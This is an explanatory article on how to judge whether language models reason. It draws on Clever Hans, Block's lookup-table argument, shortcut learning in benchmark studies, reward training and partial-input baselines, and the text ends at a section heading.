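# Judging whether a language model reasons: how text-trained systems give the appearance, and how it misleads evaluators

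## What it would mean for a language model to reason

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Most models in use, including those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. These models answer questions in logic, mathematics and programming, often correctly, and often with working that reads like a person's. Researchers disagree about whether the models reach these answers by reasoning, and about what evidence could settle the question.

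Reasoning here has its ordinary sense of reaching a sound conclusion by linking steps, each of which follows from the ones before it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay on the dispute, defines the word in much the same way. The definition concerns how someone reaches a conclusion, but an evaluator of a language model mostly sees the conclusion, perhaps with some text that came before it, and has to infer the rest.

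### From predicting text to writing out steps

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text "seven times eight is", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training on a large body of text adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To produce text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Truth and logic play no explicit part in this procedure, but it doesn't exclude them, since working out a proof may be a good way to predict its last line.

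Developers then train the model further, often using rewards when a program can check the answers. The model makes many attempts, a checker marks each one, and training makes the kinds of output that earned a reward more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because code either runs or fails, and a proof is either correct or not. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training favours any text that leads to a correct answer, whether or not the steps make sense.

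A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes between the question and its answer. In 2022 researchers found that models made fewer mistakes on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. The model predicts each token from the text before it, which includes the chain of thought so far, so the chain of thought can change the answer.

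A reasoning model writes at length before it answers, without being prompted to, because its developers have trained it to do so, mostly by rewarding correct answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw written reasoning, so an outside evaluator often has only the answer and a tidied summary.

### Clever Hans

Psychologists met the same difficulty in Berlin in 1904. Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had spent years teaching a horse named Hans, who answered sums by tapping a forefoot. Hans also appeared to read, spell, tell the date and pick out the wrong note in a chord. Fraud looked unlikely because Hans answered strangers when his owner was away, and thousands of spectators, including experienced horse trainers, could find no signal. That September, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus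 manager, reported that it had found no tricks. Many people concluded that the horse could think, although the commission had not said so.

The psychologist Carl Stumpf, one of the thirteen, then began a closer investigation and put his co-worker Oskar Pfungst in charge of the experiments. Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, describes two main controls. In one, he varied whether anybody present knew the answer. Von Osten would whisper a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst would whisper another, and Hans had to add them, so neither man knew the sum. They immediately repeated the test with the sum known. In the other, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders and varied whether the questioner stood in view.

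| Task | Correct with the cue available | Correct with the cue removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral on a card (questioner knows it, or does not) | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two whispered numbers (questioners know the sum, or do not) | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Tapping a requested number in blinders (questioner in view, or not) | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

So Hans needed to see a person who knew the answer. Pfungst found out why by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Questioners were unaware of making these movements.

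Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, kept still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six similar tests had the same result. They are stronger evidence than the failures alone, because they show that Hans followed the cue even when it contradicted the arithmetic. The cue also explained why Hans seemed thoughtful. If the questioner raised his head a moment late, Hans had already begun another tap and drew his foot back before it landed, so spectators thought he had caught his own mistake.

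The controls could fail. Von Osten's first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests with them nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans got 72% of those right. Anyone who counted them as tests without sight, as von Osten did, would have found Hans correct about half the time in such tests and concluded that he did not need to see the questioner. In a test of the calendar, Hans got 4 of 14 dates right when the questioner did not know the answers, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew those four. Von Osten also ran experiments to prove that Hans worked by hearing. The results matched his predictions almost exactly, but Pfungst could not reproduce them.

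Evaluators of language models now use much the same method that Pfungst used with the horse Clever Hans. They guess which cue might be producing the right answers, remove it, and compare scores with and without it. The cue may be a telltale word in the question, or a copy of the question in the training data. One detail of Pfungst's design deserves to be copied more often. He left the blinders on when the questioner stepped back into view, and Hans then did well, so discomfort could not explain his failures when the questioner was out of sight. A tester who rewrites a question to remove a cue also needs to check that the rewriting did not make the question harder in some other way.

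### Right answers, reliability and procedure

Hans's admirers were correct that he gave right answers. They went wrong in what they inferred from it. When people say that a language model can reason, they may be making any of three claims:

- Right answers: the model answers the questions on some test correctly.
- Reliability: the model answers correctly across the whole class of problems that the test stands for, including problems nobody has tried on it.
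- Procedure: the model gets its answers by steps that follow the structure of the problem.

A program can give the right answer to a syllogism without being reliable. From the premises that all sparrows are birds and all birds have feathers, it follows that all sparrows have feathers. A program that ignored the premises and only checked whether real sparrows have feathers would also answer that the conclusion follows. It would give the same answer if the premises were that all sparrows are animals and some animals have feathers, but it would then be wrong, because the conclusion is still true but no longer follows. The program uses the truth of the conclusion as a shortcut, meaning a feature of the question that predicts the right answer on a given test without the inference that the test's makers wanted to measure.

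Reliability can also exist without the procedure. Each of the three statements in a classical syllogism takes one of four forms (all are, none are, some are, some are not), and the terms can stand in four arrangements, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 patterns. Someone could print all 256 with "valid" or "invalid" beside each. A program that matched every question to its row would never miss a syllogism, and at no point would it work out that the sparrows fall within the birds and the birds within the feathered things. Given three premises instead of two, it has no row to consult. (Matching a pattern does take some account of the problem's form, so the line between recall and procedure is not perfectly sharp.)

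A system can also have the procedure and still get the answer wrong. For example, a student who understands how premises link may misread "some" as "all". Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular test under particular conditions.

How much each claim matters depends on the use. If someone can check every answer, right answers may be enough. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gave Quanta Magazine the example of AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the structure of proteins. Nobody knows what statistical associations it uses, she said, but they seem to work. If no one checks each answer, the user depends on the system's reliability. Evidence about its procedure is then valuable because it gives a reason to expect success on problems that no test included. Mitchell wants systems to get right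 answers for the right reasons so that people can trust them, including in fields where checking is hard.

### Block's lookup table

The printed list of 256 patterns is a lookup table, which stores answers so that they don't have to be worked out. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives a more familiar example, the multiplication table that children learn by heart. A child who had memorised every product of two-digit and three-digit numbers would not need to work any of them out. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block used this idea as the basis for the best-known argument against purely behavioural tests of intelligence.

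In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block criticized the Turing test. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block granted the test's defenders, for the sake of argument, that everyone could agree on what counts as a sensible reply. He then asked whether the capacity to reply sensibly to anything would be enough for intelligence.

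Block imagines a machine built from every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour, a very large but finite number. A large team of programmers goes through the strings and records on tape those that read as conversations in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by asking what a particular person would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine searches the tape for strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types out that string's second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine searches for strings that begin with all three sentences, and it continues this way for the hour. It replies sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

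Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He ruled out some ways of producing it, such as searching a tape, but did not require an intelligent machine to work as people do. Martians, for example, might have a quite different psychology and still be fully intelligent. Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes Block's conclusion in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, and holds that the tape-searching machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence.

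The obvious objection is size. Block himself calculated that if there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them, the tape needs 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that this didn't matter because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a counterexample to that kind of claim only has to be logically possible.

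That reply works against a definition, but it is less useful for judging an actual machine, because any table that could physically exist would cover only very short conversations. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber estimated from physics that the universe can store at most about 10^200 bits. The number of possible conversations doubles with every additional bit of length, so a table that filled the universe could cover conversations of only about 670 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10^200). English carries roughly one bit per letter, so this is some 140 words, which a judge talking at normal speed would get through in less than a minute. Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) added the time that signals need to travel through so large a store. His blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*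 (2015) gave the resulting limit as a test of a few seconds at most.

Shieber also needed a way to generalize from the questions a judge asks to those the judge could have asked, and his method applies to any scored test. Suppose a system can correctly answer at most half of the questions in some class. The chance that it gets more than three quarters of k randomly drawn questions right is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A modest sample can therefore be very good evidence of reliability.

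The words "at random" matter because a questioner who keeps to subjects the program handles well will produce a transcript that impresses onlookers but carries no information about the program's general capacity. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo". Test questions for language models are almost never drawn at random from everything the test is supposed to represent. A larger sample also does not help when every question comes with the same cue, so another thousand correct sums for von Osten would not have shown that Hans could do arithmetic.

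The size reply does establish that no physical system can hold a long, unrestricted conversation by pure recall. Some philosophers go further and argue that, to explain how a compact program could pass the test, one would have to suppose that it contains representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, describes this argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He finds it extremely interesting but takes no position on what it implies about minds.

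That step is harder to justify for language models, because a model is incomparably smaller than Block's tape. If it responds sensibly to a wide range of new questions, it must be doing something other than looking up whole responses. But there are many possibilities between a complete table and a general procedure. Block imagined a hybrid that combined a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning them into questions. Much of the present disagreement is about what language models have between those two extremes.

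### Who argues from which claim

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, sets out the best-known sceptical position. It argues that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to how such sequences combine in its training data, without reference to what they mean. ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) High scores do not refute this by themselves, because the argument is about how the model produces its answers, and a model that did this stitching well enough would also score highly. The journalist Kelsey Piper has objected that the label fits only the initial training on text and leaves out the later training, which rewards accurate answers.

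Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has a more specific hypothesis that does cover reasoning models. He told Quanta Magazine that they perform "approximate retrieval" over their training data, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, written reasoning works like mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. It adds text to the model's input that makes a suitable continuation more likely, and the literal meaning of that text may hardly matter. Kambhampati accepts that the models get results. "We are in wondrous times," he said of OpenAI's 2026 solution to the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. But he doubts that the models usually learn the algorithm behind the steps, and he thinks they become unreliable beyond a certain limit. Apple researchers exposed this limit with puzzles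 in 2025, and newer models have raised it unevenly.

The hypothesis that a language model retrieves answers instead of reasoning can explain success on any new problem as retrieval of something similar, unless it specifies in advance how approximate the retrieval can be. It becomes testable once it predicts which problems a model should fail, and many experiments on language models are in effect attempts to find such problems.

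Others judge a system by what it can do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought Turing's test was strong enough as a test of thinking. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than to discount it because of how they do it. That position is defensible when the question is whether the answers are right, and it may be enough for someone who wants a theorem proved. But Bubeck also said that the model behind the unit distance proof reasons as a human would, and he pointed to its written reasoning, of which OpenAI had released a rewritten summary. That claim is about how the model reached the proof, so it needs evidence beyond the proof itself.

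Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, mainly wants a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. A fair part of the dispute would probably go away if everyone said which of these claims they were defending. Some of it would certainly remain, because Kambhampati and Bubeck already know that they disagree about procedure.

### False credit and false denial

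An evaluator can give a model false credit for reasoning that did not happen, or make a false denial of reasoning that did. Block expected human judges to make both errors. They would be too liberal with cleverly built but mindless machines, as when Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to his program in private. They would also be too chauvinist, rejecting a genuinely intelligent machine because its style of thought seemed machine-like.

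With language models, false denials of reasoning more often start from a mistake by the model. It fails a question that a child could answer, and the observer concludes that its other answers came from luck or memory. The conclusion may be right, but the failure could also have a cause incidental to the reasoning, as when a student misreads a word. Bubeck, for example, attributes the Apple results to a quirk of training in models that are now obsolete.

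Suspicion alone is not enough, because a tester who assumes a hidden cue behind every success will never recognize real ability. Pfungst's tests were fair to Hans because a horse that could add would have passed them. Such a horse would have tapped the right sum even when nobody present knew it, and blinders would have made little difference.

Evaluators can easily make both errors with current models. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which human mathematicians had not been able to solve. Yet leading models still get some questions wrong that most people would consider elementary.

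## How predicting text can yield right answers without reasoning

The way language models are trained helps explain why one can solve an open problem but miss an elementary question. In training on text, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters) to lower this penalty. The penalty does not depend on why the token came next, so a valid inference and a coincidence in the data lower it equally if they raise the right token's probability by the same amount. Through small adjustments, the model often learns the coincidence first.

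### A small example with numbers

Suppose a training set has 1,000 logic problems. Each gives a list of rules and a statement, and ends with "true" if the statement follows from the rules and "false" if it doesn't. Half the lists have 10 rules and half have 40. The answer is "true" for 400 of the 500 long problems and 100 of the 500 short ones, so the two answers are equally common overall.

A model that has learned nothing else will give each answer a probability of 50%, for an average penalty of 1 bit per problem (taking logarithms to base 2). If it learns the connection with length, and gives "true" 80% for long lists and 20% for short ones, the average penalty falls to 0.72 bits. Working out every answer would reduce the penalty to zero, so training still favors doing that. But if a set of cues together predicted 99% of the answers, the penalty would be only 0.08 bits, and training would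 exert almost no pressure to learn anything better.

Now rebalance the set, so that half the long problems and half the short ones are true. Four programs would score as follows, if 40% of the problems have easy proofs and these are spread evenly:

| Program | Original set | Rebalanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% |
| Answers "true" for long lists, "false" for short ones | 80% | 50% |
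| Works out the easy proofs, goes by length for the rest | 88% | 70% |
| Works out every answer | 100% | 100% |

A real model probably resembles the mixed program more than the one that only looks at length. The mixed program's 18-point fall shows it uses the shortcut. But 70% is well above chance, and a tester who reported only the fall would overlook the problems the program did work out.

### The logic-problem paradox

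Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, ran a real version of this example. Each of their problems lists facts ("Alice is smart") and rules ("If smart and cautious, sad"), and the task is to determine whether another adjective follows. A problem has between 5 and 30 adjectives, and proofs take up to six steps. The researchers trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to answer true or false in one pass, without writing out any steps. They also worked out by hand a setting of BERT's parameters that solves every problem of this kind, so the network being too small could not explain a failure.

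They generated the problems in two ways. For the rules-first set, they drew facts and rules at random and then computed which adjectives followed. For the answers-first set, they decided at random which adjectives would be true and then drew facts and rules to fit. Either method can produce any problem in the class, and the same logic solves them all.

| Trained on | Tested on | No steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
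|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

A model trained on both sets together scored high on both. But its accuracy was 55.2% on six-step problems from a third set, which differed from the answers-first set only in having more alternative proofs.

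The paradox is that getting 99% on a set that covers the whole class of problems should require having learned the logic, yet a model that had learned it shouldn't fail on any of these sets. Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT had learned statistical features of the problems, not how to reason. That is right if reasoning means a procedure that works for the whole class. But the table also shows that what the rules-first model learned partly carried over to the unfamiliar set, where it got 96% of three-step problems right but failed on long proofs.

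One of the statistical features was the number of rules. Problems with more rules are more likely to be true, because an extra rule can make a new proof possible but can never undo an old one. In the rules-first set, about half of the problems with 38 rules were true, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. The researchers rebalanced the set to remove this correlation and trained BERT again. Accuracy on six-step problems from the answers-first set rose from 57.3% to 68.1%, so the rule count explained only part of the failure.

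Removing every such feature is not practical. Some are hard to think of, such as the average number of conditions in a rule (a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one). Features also combine, and balancing a combination requires generating many more problems. Among generated problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true and only 9.2% are false, so the researchers would need to generate more than five times as many problems as they kept to get equal numbers of each. If they also fixed the average rule length within a narrow range, 97.5% would be true and they would need 20 times as many. Fixing the number of rules as well would raise this to more than 55 times, and that would balance only one of a great many combinations of values.

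The connection between rules and truth comes from logic, not from careless question-writing. Tests in ordinary English also contain cues that come from how people wrote the questions, and the HANS test checks whether models rely on such cues.

### Written steps on unfamiliar problems

BERT had to answer immediately, but a model that writes out its steps can use each one to produce the next, which might make the actual procedure easier to learn. Zhao, Tan and colleagues at Arizona State University tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They trained models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The training examples applied operations in sequence and showed the intermediate string before the answer.

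The models got every step and every answer right on combinations of operations that were in the training data. On a new combination of the same two operations, they got 0.01% of the problems completely right. Their written steps were always correct, but their final answers were almost always wrong, because the models followed the most similar combination they had seen. The reverse also happened. When a model trained on only one order of the two operations had to apply them in the other order, it always wrote the wrong steps but gave the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result. An evaluator who marked only the answers would have given it full marks.

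Changes in length and format similarly reduced accuracy. After training on four-letter strings, the models got no strings of three or five letters right, and they tended to add or drop letters to reach four. Inserting meaningless tokens into the question also lowered accuracy, and inserting more lowered it further.

The models recovered quickly after further training in which as little as 0.015% of the data showed the missing combination. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models depend on having seen similar patterns. But models that had learned each operation properly and just didn't yet combine them freely would also be expected to recover quickly, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

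### A puzzle solver that fails on solved puzzles

A model can also fail on easy cases when, unlike in the logic problems, no cue gives the answer away. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) demonstrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia, a journalist, wrote out a million random boards as strings of tokens, each followed by the moves that a conventional program used to solve it. He then trained a small GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, to predict the next token.

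The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards. It had not memorised them, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion solvable arrangements and the training data covered about one in ten million. Then Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves and tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already in order, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

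The cause is that practically no training solution started from a nearly solved board, although every one passed through such boards on its way to the end. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million of them would most likely include none.

The 3,000 random boards were good evidence of how the model performs on random boards, where it is in fact 99.9% reliable. Easy boards are so rare among them that failing every one would hardly change the figure. Someone who began with the easy board would probably have decided that the model could not play at all, because a person who fails an easy board would certainly fail a scrambled one. That inference assumes the player learned the puzzle by starting with easy positions, as people do, so it does not hold for a model that learned from a million hard ones.

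### From small models to large ones

It is fair to object that results from models this small are weak evidence about commercial ones. Goedecke raises this objection to the Arizona State study in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, putting its model at about 600,000 parameters. He does not think a network of that size can break the operations into parts and recombine them. He also argues that applying fixed operations to letters is computation, whereas reasoning requires choosing among approaches and abandoning bad ones, as reasoning models do when they write "wait". He points out that people also do badly outside their own field.

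The study partly addresses the point about size. It includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and two released models, of 8 and 14 billion, that the researchers trained further on the letter tasks. All showed the same pattern. But further training on only four-letter strings may teach a capable model that answers have four letters, and it doesn't measure how the model would handle the task with only its general training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare a test with a commercial model's training data, because the companies don't publish it.

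In one study's example, a Google Gemini model reasoned that 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that the United States was founded in a normal year. When a journalist later tried the question for The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered correctly.

More varied training data may matter as much as size. Earlier researchers had found that small Transformers (the network design behind nearly all current language models) could use a known word in a new position but not a known phrase structure. In one standard test, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear in training only as the object of a sentence, and the model must then interpret them as the subject. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) found that models got better at this task when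 the training data included more kinds of noun phrase. Across their experiments, variety helped with new structures about as much as with new words. Many had previously attributed the difficulty with structures to the Transformer itself.

A model trained on much of the internet has had far more varied training data than any of these small ones. That variety should make it better at new combinations, but it also leaves fewer combinations that are new to the model, so either effect could explain a higher score. The small experiments establish that next-token training can produce near-perfect scores without the model learning the general procedure, even when its written steps are fluent, but they can't show how often this happens in a large model.

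### Common numbers and common words

Larger models provide more direct evidence. A valid procedure should work equally well on common and rare numbers, since multiplying by 23 takes the same steps as multiplying by 24. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number occurred in the public training text of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and compared the counts with the model's accuracy at arithmetic. In some tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of numbers than on the rarest tenth. This is a correlation, and common numbers may be easier for other reasons, but a gap that large is hard to explain if the model simply carries out the multiplication.

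McCoy and colleagues (2023) looked for similar effects in GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in *Embers of Autoregression*. They expected a model trained to predict text to do better when the right answer is likely text, even if the question fully determines the answer. One test used a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed distance along the alphabet. Although the decoding procedure is the same for every message, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the solution was an ordinary sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one.

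The same group later tested o1 and found it much better overall, particularly on rare versions of common tasks. On the cipher, it got 92% of the most probable messages right and 47% of the least probable. So training a model to reason at length reduced the errors, but they were still more common on improbable messages. GPT-J, GPT-4 and o1 are all old models by late 2026, and their scores don't show the limits of current ones. The method is still useful for predicting where any errors will be most common.

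A model that does better on common text than on rare text may still be following a procedure. Suppose it decodes a message letter by letter and occasionally slips. Its bias toward likely words will correct slips in ordinary text and introduce them in strange text, so it will do better on ordinary messages even though it is mostly decoding them. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) gives a more sceptical account, in which models match pieces of a problem to pieces they have seen. Researchers who look inside models have also found some that do arithmetic with collections of rules of thumb.

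### Learning a method from documents

All this could suggest that a model gets answers right because those answers, or something very like them, were in its training data. Ruis and colleagues (2024) tested that idea in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of five million training documents. For each question, they used a mathematical approximation to estimate how much each document had contributed to the model's response, because retraining the model without each one would be prohibitively expensive.

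The most influential documents often contained the answer to factual questions, such as the name of a capital city, but almost never the answer to simple mathematics problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For the mathematics problems, many of the influential documents instead showed how to do that kind of calculation, with other numbers or in computer code. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others. The models also relied less on any single document for mathematics than for facts.

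This is good evidence against the idea that language models only retrieve answers, at least for these tasks, but weaker evidence that they reason. The sample was a small part of the training data, so the answers could have been elsewhere in it, and the influence scores are estimates. Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" could also cover retrieving a method and fitting new numbers into it, though that seems to differ little from what a student does with a textbook formula. The findings fit well with the frequency effects, since a model can learn a method from worked examples and still carry it out more accurately on the numbers that appear most often in its training data.

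### What reward training adds

The later training that rewards reasoning models for correct answers weakens some shortcuts. Guessing "true" from the length of a list earns a reward at least half the time, but no similar guess will produce the right six-digit number, so on problems like that a model usually earns more reward by working out the answer.

The reward still does not depend on the written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding only the final answer is not enough to make the answer depend on the written reasoning, or to let a reader check the answer from it. But such training can produce a general procedure when the training data are suitable. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a Transformer rewarded only for final answers to problems that needed at most four steps went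 on to solve problems that needed up to eleven. The Arizona State models failed at this sort of extension to new lengths, though this task, like theirs, was artificial.

Researchers disagree about whether reward training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more dependably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before reward training, called base models, with the same models afterward. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

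A made-up case shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@128, the chance of solving a given problem at least once in 128 attempts, is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92%. Reward training then raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@128 falls to 50%.

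With so many attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the model's written steps on the hardest problems. Of 25 very hard school mathematics problems that a base model had solved at least once, 24 had at least one attempt with valid reasoning. On a harder competition, the base model could also solve almost every problem that a reward-trained model could. They concluded that current reward training brings out good reasoning that the base model can already produce, and that a small model gains new reasoning patterns when it trains on solutions written by a stronger model.

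Several replies dispute this. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the intermediate steps were also right, and by that measure reward training did extend what the models could do. Others found that much longer training uncovered strategies that the base model could not reach. The literature review in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) covers both findings. It also notes that random rewards improve scores under some conditions, which makes it harder to credit the rewards with teaching the model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that the training mainly affects a few tokens that determine how the answer proceeds. A base model given just those tokens from the reward-trained model recovers most of the difference in accuracy.

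The clearest evidence that reward training can produce new abilities comes from an experiment with fully known training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model on rules for rewriting strings, one rule at a time. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They then rewarded the model for reaching the right final symbol, and included problems whose step-by-step solution was too long for the 256 tokens it could write. The model began to combine steps, going from "bae" to "a" directly. Most of these combined steps were valid, and the model reused them on other problems. With 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, the base model solved 17.5% of the problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reward training, 16 attempts were enough to solve such problems reliably.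 A second experiment, in which a released model with 4 billion parameters simplified logic circuits, had a similar result.

Yang (2026) studied 20 released models in *What Outcome RL Buys* and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Yang divided each model's improvement into finishing before the token limit, getting more answers right among those it finished, and solving problems that the base model had finished eight times and got wrong every time. The last added at most 2.1 percentage points on any set of problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the reward-trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang sampled more attempts or read the solutions. When the token limit already gave the base model room to finish, the gain was mostly in reliability.

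These two results conflict less than they seem to. In the string experiment, the base model failed because the ordinary solution did not fit, so under Yang's method much of the model's later improvement would probably count as finishing. Yet the model finished by using valid multi-step moves that were absent from its earlier training, which most people would call learning something. Yang's models had also trained on a stronger model's reasoning before the reward training that Yang measured, so they may have had less left to discover.

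An evaluator can leave part of this dispute open. If a base model solves a problem by valid steps in one attempt out of fifty, the ability to reason about that problem came from predicting text, and reward training made the ability dependable. The largest models in Yue's and Yang's comparisons had 32 billion parameters. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not release the base versions of their strongest models, so outside researchers cannot repeat the comparisons on the systems that now prove new theorems.

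## Testing whether the questions give their answers away

A score on a reasoning test means little if a model can find the answers without most of the question. To check for this, researchers hide the part that the inference depends on and score a model on the rest. In an inference test they might show only the conclusion, without the premise, and in a multiple-choice test they show only the options. This score is called a partial-input baseline, and it should be no better than chance if the visible part doesn't reveal the answer.

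Guessing can score higher than one divided by the number of options if a model favors a letter that is correct more often than the others. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, hid the questions of a Ukrainian exam for judges and showed Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B only the four options for each. The model got 29.2% right, which could be mistaken for a small leak. It had answered A 92% of the time, and A was the right answer to 29% of the questions, so this habit alone would have produced a score of 28.7%. One remedy is to repeat each question with the right option in each of the four positions. A model that ignores what the options say will then average exactly 25%, whichever letter it prefers.

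*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) is an example of good reporting. Alongside its main results, it reports the score from always picking the option that was most often correct in training (28.1%). It also includes a test that pairs each question with the options from a different question. A model that uses the question should drop to chance on this test.

### Reading the gap

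Suppose a model gets 80% of 1,000 four-option questions right, and 45% when it sees only the options. If it knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is s + (1 − s)/4, so we can estimate s as (score − 0.25)/0.75. This gives an s of 73% when the model sees the whole question and 27% when it sees only the options.

So the model can answer about 730 of the questions without luck. It needed to see the question for about 460 of these, but the options may be enough for the other 270. The model may have chosen those 270 answers from the options alone, or it may have read the questions and worked the answers out as it did for the others. The gap between the two scores is therefore the minimum that seeing the questions contributed.

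### Labels guessed from one sentence

This check became widely known through tests of natural language inference. Each item has two sentences, and the model must classify the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. Researchers built two large collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, by showing paid workers a sentence and asking them to write one new sentence of each kind.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone, using only words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, whereas always giving the most common label would have scored 34% to 35%.

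The workers' sentences followed patterns, which Gururangan and colleagues called annotation artifacts. Workers often contradicted a sentence by negating it, so words like "nobody" and "never" became signs of contradiction. One worker, given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, wrote that she was not taking money for them. "Sleeping" was also a sign of contradiction, because it contradicts almost any activity, and so was "cat", probably because so many of the original sentences described photographs of dogs. Sentences that followed from the first tended to be short and use general words like "animal" and "outdoors". Those that might or might not be true were longer and often added a purpose.

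They then split the SNLI test by whether the classifier had guessed the label. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the items it got wrong. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on the artifacts. This is probably correct, though 72.7% is about twice chance, so the system was also doing something else. Deleting the easy items would not have fixed the test, because removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

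### HANS

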